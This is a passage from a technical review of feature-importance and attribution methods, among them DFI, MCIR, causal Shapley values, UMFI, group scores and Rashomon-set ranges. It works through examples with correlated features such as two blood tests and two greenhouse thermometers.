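These are exactly the Shapley effects. DFI and the Shapley effects agree for every linear model of two standardised normal features, but DFI does not require refitting the model for each set of features.

The result depends on the transformation. Du and colleagues also cover maps that process the features one after another. If the exact test comes first in such a map, their formula gives it a score of 1 and the cheap test 0.980, which equal the variance each test explains alone. If the cheap test comes first, the exact test scores 0.961 and the cheap test 0.980, so the test that the model does not use ranks higher. The scores of two identical features also depend on the transformation. The paper's worked example gives each the full variance, because it stores their signal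 in a single latent feature, while the default formula gives each half.

Du and colleagues accept this dependence. They call DFI a family of estimands and compare choosing a transformation to choosing a loss function, which an analyst should report. But a clinic can usually choose a loss function based on which prediction errors matter most, and it is less clear why it would prefer one transformation over another.

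In simulations with $Y = 5X_1$ plus noise and a correlation of 0.8 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, DFI gave $X_1$ at least 16 of the 25 units of explained variance. The DFI formula gives 17 for $X_1$ and 8 for $X_2$, while the exact LOCO score of $X_1$ is 9. In a second model, which adds the cosines of two features, Du and colleagues report that Shapley values substantially underestimated the importance of both. Exact Shapley effects always sum to the explained variance, so any shortfall in the total must come from estimation, not the measure itself.

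Another of their tests is less favourable to DFI. They let $Y = 5X_1$ plus noise and $X_2 = 3X_1^2$ plus noise. $X_2$ depends on how far $X_1$ is from zero but not on its sign, so it cannot reduce squared prediction error, either alone or together with $X_1$. DFI and the researchers' estimated Shapley values both gave $X_2$ credit anyway, although its exact Shapley effect is zero. Du and colleagues describe this case as misspecified for their method, but argue that $X_2$ may be valuable for prediction because it reduces uncertainty about the size of $X_1$.

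The confidence intervals also need more testing. They contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the paper reports this only for irrelevant features. Its theory of normally distributed errors does not apply to those features, because it requires a true importance above zero. The theory also requires accurate estimates of both the regression function and the transformation, which Du and colleagues acknowledge are hard to obtain with many features.

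The DFI application has 832 features and only 611 samples of HIV-1, some of which resist an antibody called VRC01. DFI found 30 significant features, and the most important ones described the antibody's binding site and nearby sugar molecules. An earlier analysis with a different estimand had implicated the same biology. This agreement supports the relevance of those features, but not the way DFI divides credit among them, for which no correct division is known.

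### MCIR

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, take the opposite approach and credit a feature only for information that closely related features lack. The name stands for Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, and the score explains the output $Q$ of a fixed model. The procedure first selects a neighbourhood $\Phi(i)$ for each feature, typically from at most six others that correlate with it at 0.6 or more. It then estimates how much information the neighbourhood provides about the output, $H_i = I(Q; X_{\Phi(i)})$, and how much the feature adds, $U_i = I(Q; X_i \mid X_{\Phi(i)})$. The score is

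$$C_i = \frac{2U_i}{2U_i + H_i}.$$

It is 0 if the feature adds nothing to its neighbours, and 1 if it is informative and the neighbours alone are not.

The definition requires finite information, which rules out the hormone example because an exact continuous measurement provides infinitely many bits about itself. Sengupta and colleagues use a noisy version, $Q = X_1 + 0.5X_3 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.25, $X_2$ is a near-copy of $X_1$, and $X_3$ is independent of both. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.99 and are each other's neighbours, their scores are 0.07 and 0.

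The independent feature $X_3$ has no correlated neighbours, so $H_3 = 0$ and its score is 1. Its score would still be 1 if its coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.5. An MCIR score is relative to a feature's own neighbours, so a ranking across neighbourhoods can put a trivial feature above the main one. Sengupta and colleagues therefore exclude empty neighbourhoods from their ranking comparisons, but the procedure still uses an empty neighbourhood when no candidate passes the correlation threshold.

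The choice of neighbours matters just as much for $X_1$. If its neighbourhood contained $X_3$ instead of $X_2$, its score would rise from 0.07 to 0.95. In one series of simulations with 48 combinations of sample size and settings, the automatic selection chose a single neighbour every time. One neighbour is enough to detect a near-copy, but a column that is the sum of two others can still keep a positive score, even though those two columns together make it redundant.

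Sengupta and colleagues report the clearest advantage in experiments where they added near-duplicate features themselves. Results on real data, including 561 measurements from smartphone sensors, were mixed. They also note that LOCO, Shapley effects and MCIR measure different quantities and need not rank features in the same order.

### Scores that need a causal graph

Marginal attribution does not account for how changing one characteristic of a person may change another. Suppose a model predicts running speed from fitness, $f(x) = x_1$, and does not use hours of training, $x_2$. Fitness and training have a correlation of 0.6, and a runner is one standard deviation above average on both. If training made this runner fit, a coach may want the explanation to credit training.

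Two methods from 2020 make this possible. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed, use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes arrive before their effects. The analyst has to know at least part of the causal order. Causal Shapley values, by Heskes and colleagues, change the value function to

$$v(S) = \mathbb E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

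where the intervention applies to the runner and not to the program's input fields. The analyst must also know whether two features are correlated because one influences the other or because something else influences both. The table gives the scores for fitness and training, in that order.

| Causal assumption | Asymmetric Shapley values | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Training improves fitness | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.3) |
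| Fit people train more | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A third factor, such as age, affects both | (0.7, 0.3) | (1, 0) |

In the first row, the asymmetric method adds training first. Training one standard deviation above average raises expected fitness by 0.6, so training gets a score of 0.6 and fitness gets the rest. The causal method averages over both orders, and training adds nothing once fitness is known, so training gets half as much. In the last row, neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric method averages over both orders and reduces to ordinary conditional attribution, while the causal method reduces to marginal attribution.

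All three causal assumptions are compatible with the same data. Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, mention a similar case with three variables, in which a chain from $X$ through $Z$ to $Y$ produces the same pattern of dependence as a common cause $Z$ of $X$ and $Y$. A larger sample of runners would not help to choose between such graphs, but an experiment that assigned training at random could.

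Rozenfeld thinks researchers should welcome causal information in Shapley values, even if it consists of assumptions, because otherwise the method makes assumptions of its own. Stating assumptions lets other people dispute them, but an analyst who is unsure of the causal graph should report the scores under each plausible one. Here the asymmetric score for training would range from 0 to 0.6, which may be too wide a range for the coach to use.

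### Features that cancel noise

A feature can be useful to a model even if, on its own, it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a speaker together with background noise, $X_1 = S + D$, and a second, farther away, records only the noise, $X_2 = D$. The speech $S$ and noise $D$ are independent and standard normal, and the target is the speech, $Y = S$. The best model subtracts the second recording from the first, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, and makes no errors. Statisticians call $X_2$ a suppressor variable. All of its information about the speech is synergistic, meaning that it is available only in combination with $X_1$.

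| Measure | Speech microphone | Noise microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1 |

Four of the five measures correctly assign importance to the noise microphone, because without it the best possible model would explain only half of the variance. But these scores are not evidence that the microphone picks up speech.

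Stefan Haufe and colleagues pointed out this mistake in brain imaging in 2014. A model that decodes a mental state from many sensors may give a large weight to a sensor that records only noise, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the brain region under it is involved in the task. Rick Wilming and colleagues later analysed a simple classification problem with correlated noise. Most of the attribution methods they studied assigned importance to a feature that had no statistical association with the target.

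This counts as an error only if the score is supposed to show such an association. An engineer who wants to know whether the second microphone is worth keeping needs its LOCO score of 0.5. A neuroscientist looking for active regions needs a measure that gives a feature like this 0, for example the variance it explains alone.

Janssen and colleagues designed ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI) for scientists who want to learn about data rather than about a model. UMFI removes all information about a feature from the other features, then measures how much the feature improves prediction when added to what is left. To score the noise microphone, UMFI subtracts the part of the first recording that the noise microphone predicts. This leaves pure speech, which predicts the target perfectly, so the noise microphone adds nothing and scores 0.

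If we use explained variance to measure accuracy and the data are jointly normal, UMFI equals the variance that a feature explains alone, so the hormone tests score 1 and 0.980. Adding a copy of a feature does not reduce its score. Janssen and colleagues require this property because a duplicate column doesn't change how the original relates to the outcome. UMFI can differ from the variance explained alone when features interact. If $Y$ is 1 exactly when two independent fair bits differ, each bit alone explains nothing, but UMFI gives both a positive score.

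Janssen and colleagues also require that a feature get a positive score exactly when there is a causal path between it and the outcome, in either direction, or the two share a common cause. They prove that UMFI meets this requirement for jointly normal data, provided no causal effects cancel out exactly. The noise microphone has neither relationship to the speech, since their only connection is that both affect the first recording.

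Marginal contribution feature importance, an older score by Catav and colleagues for the same purpose, gives a different answer. It is the largest improvement that a feature brings to any set of the other features. The noise microphone adds 0.5 to the speech microphone, so its score is 0.5. Janssen and colleagues list credit for unrelated features as one of this score's weaknesses. For the hormone tests, however, the two methods agree exactly. The goal of "explaining the data" therefore does not determine what a score should measure, and the disagreement may not appear until someone tries an example with a suppressor.

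### After the estimand is fixed

The five rows for the hormone tests no longer conflict once each has its own definition. Some of these definitions also don't depend on a particular model. Variance explained alone, LOCO and Shapley effects, as Du and colleagues define them, are properties of the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, so two analysts with different software and enough data should get the same values.

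Like marginal scores, permutation importance varies between models with similar accuracy. If the clinic's software predicted the hormone level from the cheap test, $f(x) = 0.99x_2$, its mean squared error would be only 0.020, but the permutation importance of the two tests would be 0 and 1.960 instead of 2 and 0.

Conditional permutation importance is 0 for both tests in this second model. The model does not use the exact test, so replacing that test's values has no effect. Replacing a patient's cheap-test result with that of another patient who has the same hormone level changes individual predictions, but their average accuracy stays the same. An auditor relying on this measure could conclude that the model needs neither test, although it would fail completely without the cheap one. The scores also no longer match LOCO, which is still 0.020 and 0, because the equality that Du and colleagues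 prove holds only if the model is the true regression function.

Other estimands depend on a choice that the data cannot determine. DFI is undefined without a transformation, and MCIR is undefined without a neighbourhood for each feature. Causal scores depend on a graph that observational data may not identify. An analyst can state these choices and check how much they affect the result, but two careful analysts may still choose differently.

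When two features are exact copies, even measures without such settings do not determine which one to keep. If the cheap test became as accurate as the expensive one, LOCO would be 0 for both, and so would conditional permutation importance for any model. The clinic could drop either test but not both, and would have to choose using information outside the test results, such as price or reliability.

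## Scores for groups, ranges and partial rankings

Even when features are nearly identical, like the clinic's two blood tests, an analyst can report their importance without claiming more than the data and the model determine. The analyst can give dependent features a joint score, report a range of scores when good models differ, or leave two features unranked when the evidence does not show which is more important.

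### One score for a group

The greenhouse models $f_\alpha$ divide the effect of temperature differently between two thermometers. The two marginal scores add up to

$$(1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 = x_1 + x_2 + \alpha(x_1 - x_2).$$

Both readings are close to the true temperature $Z$, so the total stays close to $2Z$ for any moderate $\alpha$. When the thermometers read 1.01 and 0.99, raising $\alpha$ from −1 to 2 raises the first thermometer's score from 0 to 3.03 but the total only from 1.98 to 2.04.

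Adding up scores works here because each model is a sum, but it can fail when features interact. Suppose a health model multiplies BMI by age and does not use weight. All three inputs are standard normal, BMI and weight have a correlation of 0.9, and age is independent of both. For a patient whose three inputs all equal 1, the marginal scores of BMI and weight add up to 0.5, but their conditional scores add up to 0.35.

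Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by treating each group as a single player in the Shapley calculation. The members of a group are then always present or absent together, so BMI never appears without weight. They prove that marginal and conditional attribution give identical group scores if the groups are independent of each other. For any set $T$ made up of whole groups, independence means that knowing the present features does not change the distribution of the absent ones:

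$$\mathbb E[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T] = \mathbb E[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

The left side is the conditional value function and the right side is the marginal one. In the health example, both give 0.5 to the pair and 0.5 to age. Two models that make nearly the same predictions on real data also get nearly the same group scores, which is not true of marginal scores for single features. The analyst still has to accept the Shapley rule for dividing interactions between groups.

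Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the outcome was three times the product of $X_2$ and $X_3$, plus a little noise, and $X_1$ was nearly a copy of $X_2$. They trained two boosted tree models with different software. One model did not use $X_1$, and the other relied on it heavily. The models' predictions typically differed by 0.09. Their scores for $X_1$ differed by 0.18, but their joint scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ differed by only 0.05. In a second test, they trained five models on data with different amounts of noise and compared each model's scores with those of the true formula. The largest error was 0.67 for the $X_1$ score and 0.044 for the joint score.

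Some rules, such as the Owen value, divide a group's score among its members. The Owen value averages over only those orders of arrival in which the members of a group arrive consecutively, and the members' scores add up to the group's. But for the greenhouse models, its marginal version again gives the thermometers scores of $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$, so the split is as unstable as before.

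### A spoken word and its transcript

For a model that receives both speech and text, an analyst could pair each written word with the audio of the caller saying it. To remove the word, the analyst would silence the audio and delete the text together.

If each call consists of one word, all five call-centre models output 1 for an angry call and 0 when both inputs are blank. As a pair, audio and text therefore score 1 whichever model the company uses, while their separate scores range from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, depending on the model.

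A joint score cannot show which input the model used, so an analyst could not tell from it how the model would react if the transcription software failed. The audio also carries tone, so a high joint score for "fine" in the transcript and the audio may come from the word or from the way the caller said it.

Such pairs also depend on each other. A caller who says "thank" will probably say "you" next, and the voice and mood stay the same throughout the call. An analyst could merge the words into phrases and the phrases into sentences, but scores for larger groups are less informative. If every part of a call depends on every other, the only independent grouping puts the whole call into one group, whose score is the output minus the average output.

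### Choosing the groups

An analyst can form groups from knowledge of the subject, for example by combining all measures of late payment, as Nair and colleagues do. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead form them from the data. They measure the dependence between two features with the maximal information coefficient. The calculation divides a scatter plot of the two features into grids of various sizes and finds how much a point's column reveals about its row in each grid. The coefficient is the highest of these values, after an adjustment for grid size. It lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the features are independent. A clustering algorithm then merges the most dependent features first, and the analyst chooses when to stop merging.

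This method can find groups that correlation misses. In one simulation, three features were noisy versions of the square, the sine and half of a fourth feature, and two others traced a noisy circle. The information coefficient recovered both groups, while correlation with the same cut-off joined only the fourth feature and its half.

However, the coefficient measures dependence between only two features at a time, so it can miss dependence that involves three. In the earlier example of three bits, where the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ, the algorithm would leave all three separate, even though a model that uses the third bit and a model that compares the first two would make the same predictions and have different marginal scores.

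The cut-off can also change the conclusions. Miroshnikov and colleagues applied the method to 20 features of credit card customers, including six monthly bill amounts. The customer's credit limit scored higher than any single bill amount but lower than the six combined. Both rankings are correct because the first compares the limit with one month's bill and the second compares it with the whole billing history.

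If the groups remain dependent, the marginal and conditional group scores can still differ. For models that add up the contributions of two groups, the instability has the same limit as for two single features, $1/\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is now the highest correlation between any function of one group and any function of the other. At $r = 0.3$ the factor is only 1.2. In the credit data, Miroshnikov and colleagues compared two boosted models under increasingly coarse groupings. With six groups, the total difference in group scores had fallen to about the size of the difference in the models' predictions. With 12 groups, they still considered the marginal scores only crude approximations of the conditional ones.

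### Ranges over good models

A joint score does not show how much the division of importance within a group could vary. In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed measuring this variation with model class reliance, the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in the Rashomon set. A model's reliance on a feature is the feature's permutation importance for that model.

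For the greenhouse model $f_\alpha$, shuffling the first thermometer's readings raises the mean squared error by about $2(1+\alpha)^2$, which measures the model's reliance on that thermometer. With the earlier tolerance of 0.01 and accurate thermometers ($\delta = 0.01$), $\alpha$ can range from −7.1 to 7.1, so the reliance ranges from 0 to 130. With less accurate thermometers ($\delta = 0.1$), the reliance ranges from 0.18 to 5.9.

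A lower end of 0 means that some good model doesn't use the first thermometer. Temperature still matters in every one of these models, because shuffling both thermometers together, with each pair of readings kept intact, raises the error by 8. An analyst who reported only the two separate ranges could easily miss this.

Calculating such a range requires searching the Rashomon set for its extremes. According to Jin (2025), in *VAR*, researchers can now list the whole set for decision trees and for models that sum functions of single features, but can only sample it for neural networks. A sample may miss the most extreme models, which would make the range too narrow.

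For linear models there is an exact formula, and it applies to local scores too. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show that any score that is a weighted sum $a^\top\omega$ of the coefficients ranges over

$$a^\top \hat\omega \;\pm\; \sqrt{\epsilon - \hat L}\;\big\|A^{-1/2}a\big\|.$$

Here $\hat\omega$ contains the coefficients of the best model, $\hat L$ is its mean squared error, $\epsilon$ is the highest error a model can have and still count as good, and $A$ contains the average products of the features. The width of the range grows with the square root of the extra error $\epsilon - \hat L$, so quadrupling the extra error doubles the width.

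The following table applies the formula to a day when both thermometers read 1 and the unrelated third feature, which has a standard deviation of 1, is 0.5. The extra error allowed is 0.01.

| Score | Best model | Range, accurate thermometers | Range, less accurate thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thermometer | 1 | −6.1 to 8.1 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Second thermometer | 1 | −6.1 to 8.1 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
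| Both thermometers together | 2 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Third feature | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

When thermometers are more accurate, their individual scores are less certain because their readings are harder to tell apart. Their joint score is equally precise whether the thermometers are more or less accurate.

The width of these ranges depends on the chosen tolerance, so they are not confidence intervals. In the earlier example with noisy growth, 5,000 days of data gave $\alpha$ a standard error of 0.5, so a 95% confidence interval for the first thermometer's coefficient would be about 2 wide. The range in the table is 14 wide because a tolerance of 0.01 admits models that the data could rule out. A tolerance of about 0.0002 would give a range about as wide as the confidence interval. The larger tolerance makes sense if the analyst considers an extra error of 0.01 unimportant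 in practice, but then the width reflects that judgement rather than a lack of data.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The ends of a range depend on the most extreme good models, which can change with the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), by Donnelly and colleagues, reports that the size of the Rashomon set and model class reliance are unstable across bootstrap samples, datasets made by drawing rows at random with replacement from the original.

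Donnelly and colleagues therefore replace the range with a distribution. For each of $B$ bootstrap samples they find the Rashomon set $R_b$ and calculate the importance $\varphi_j(f)$ of feature $j$ in each of its models. They then estimate the probability that the importance is at most $k$ by

$$\frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\text{number of models in } R_b \text{ with } \varphi_j(f) \le k}{\text{number of models in } R_b}.$$

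Suppose there are only two bootstrap samples. The first yields 10 good models, 5 of which give the feature an importance of at most 1. The second yields 100 good models, and 10 of those do. The estimated probability that the importance is at most 1 is the average of 50% and 10%, or 30%, because each sample counts equally, however many good models it yields. An analyst can use the full distribution to find an average or the middle half of the values.

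*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a paper on the Rashomon effect, notes that the method works with almost any importance measure and gives much more stable results. Stability means that a similar dataset would produce a similar distribution. The distribution can still be wide. It would be wide for each of the accurate thermometers, because every bootstrap sample would have some good models that rely mainly on one thermometer and some that rely mainly on the other.

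The probabilities also need careful interpretation, because each is a share of the models that the analyst chose to consider. If a class contains many decision trees that express the same rule with their splits in a different order, that rule counts many times. A probability of 30% is therefore not the chance that the feature has a small effect in the world. Like a range, it also depends on the tolerance.

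### Orderings that all good models share

Laberge and colleagues keep only statements that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. For a single prediction, they first check that all the models' outputs are on the same side of the average. Next they discard any feature whose score is positive in some models and negative in others. Finally, they rank one feature above another only if its score is larger in absolute value in every model. This produces a partial ranking, in which some pairs of features have no order.

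They illustrate this with five neural networks trained on simulated data. The first two features had a correlation of 0.75 and played identical roles in the true formula, the third had a smaller effect and the fourth had none. For a case in which all four features had the same value, the average SHAP scores were 3.90, 4.65, 2.23 and −0.15. Ranking by these averages puts the second feature above the first, although the two are equally important by design. Four networks gave the same order for these two features, but the second most accurate network reversed it. The partial ranking places the first two features above the third without ordering them relative to each other, and omits the fourth because the sign of its score differed between networks.

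A partial ranking can avoid the conflict in *The Attribution Impossibility* because it leaves two features unordered whenever good models disagree about their order. This holds at least under the weaker definition of faithfulness, which permits ties.

The method requires unanimous agreement to work in every case. Suppose three models rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle rather than a ranking. But under unanimity a single unusual model can remove a statement, so the result depends heavily on which models count as good. Five networks may also be too few, because further training runs could overturn orderings on which the first five agreed. Laberge and colleagues can check agreement across the whole Rashomon set for linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests.

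A partial ranking of strongly dependent features can omit the most important information. With the accurate greenhouse thermometers, each thermometer's score can be positive or negative, so the method discards both and lists only the third feature. With the less accurate thermometers, all scores are positive, but neither thermometer can be ranked against the other or against the third feature. Scoring the thermometers jointly ranks them above the third feature in both cases, because their total is at least 1.9 and the third feature's score is 0.55.

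Laberge and colleagues set the tolerance by plotting how many statements remain as it increases and looking for a bend in the curve, after which a slightly larger tolerance makes little difference. This makes the statements less sensitive to the exact tolerance, but it does not show that the models within the tolerance are equally good for the user's purpose.

In their application to house prices, they allowed an extra error of 200 dollars, which is negligible for houses that cost between 50,000 and 500,000 dollars. But for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the predictions of the models within this limit ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. The lack of a garage lowered the house's predicted price in some of these models but not in others, so the partial ranking left the garage out. This may be partly because the models predicted different prices for the house. An analyst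 who wants to explain a particular prediction could include only models whose predictions are close to it.

The researchers also removed correlated features beforehand, keeping one from each pair with a rank correlation above 0.55. As a result, more statements hold across the models. But a reader who sees that a feature ranks first in all good models would also need to know which of its near-duplicates the analyst removed.

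### Averages over many models

DASH, the averaging method that did well in the retraining experiments, produces a single score per feature. Caraker and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Train 200 boosted tree models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree may use only 10% to 50% of the columns, so it often has to rely on one near-copy because the other is unavailable.
2. Discard models whose accuracy is not close to the best, for example within 5% of it.
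3. Start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose use of the features differs most from those already chosen, up to a total of 30.
4. Calculate marginal SHAP values for each chosen model and average them for every case and feature.
5. Check how much each feature's score varies among the models, and flag the unstable ones.

If two features are exchangeable and each leads in half of the models, their average scores are equal. For instance, when both thermometers read 1, their scores are $(1.5, 0.5)$ in the greenhouse model $f_{0.5}$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$ in $f_{-0.5}$, which average to $(1, 1)$. DASH averages the scores before taking absolute values, and this order is important. The models $f_3$ and $f_{-3}$ have scores of $(4, -2)$ and $(-2, 4)$, which also average to $(1, 1)$, but their absolute values average to $(3, 3)$.

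The average score describes the training procedure and not a single deployed model, as the example of the lender and the applicant's bonus showed. It does describe the model in use if the operator deploys the average of the models. Laberge and colleagues point out that for linear methods such as SHAP, averaging the scores of several models gives exactly the scores of a model that averages their outputs. For example, the average of $f_1$ and $f_{-1}$ is $f_0$, which drops by 1 if either thermometer falls from 1 to 0. The outputs and the scores must be on the same scale, however. If two classifiers give probabilities of 50% and 90%, their average is 70%, but averaging their log-odds gives 75%, so scores that explain log-odds would not add up to the deployed prediction.

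Researchers who want to learn about the data have a different problem, because the average depends on the training settings. Suppose an outcome depends on BMI but not on weight. If each tree is trained on a random 30% of many columns, about 30% of trees can use BMI, and another 21% can use weight but not BMI. Weight therefore has more chances to receive credit than it would if every tree could use both. Selecting models that differ as much as possible moves the average further from what ordinary training would produce.

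Averaging can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Suppose the gap in importance between two features is normally distributed across training runs, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. A single model reverses the average order 42% of the time. An average over 30 independent models reverses it 14% of the time, and an average over 400 almost never does. The averaged ranking is now reproducible, but two individual models chosen at random still disagree about as often as before, so an averaged score should come with the spread of the individual models' scores.

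### What to report

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to unstated assumptions and propose a ten-item reporting checklist. Authors would use it to state the choices that define a score: the value function, the reference input, the path for methods like Integrated Gradients, the distribution of altered inputs for methods like LIME, and the rule some methods use to pass the output back through a network's layers.

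When features are dependent, reports need to state the value function, because marginal and conditional scores are guaranteed to agree only if features are independent. If a method changes features separately, readers also need to know how far the altered inputs depart from real ones.

These choices define the score for a given model. When features are dependent, readers also need to know which models the score covers and which features the analyst combined. A report on the accurate greenhouse thermometers could contain the following.

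| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | all linear models within 0.01 of the lowest mean squared error |
| Value function and reference | marginal, relative to the average over all recorded days |
| Groups | the two thermometers, whose correlation is 0.9999; the third feature is independent of both |
| Scores | temperature 1.9 to 2.1; third feature 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Ranking | temperature above the third feature |
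| Not determined | the division between the thermometers, each of which can score from −6.1 to 8.1 |

This report would suit a grower who wants to know how much the day's warmth contributed to the predicted growth. A technician about to disconnect the second thermometer needs the scores of the installed model. If that model is $f_1$, the scores are 2 for the first thermometer and 0 for the second, and disconnecting the second will not change the prediction.
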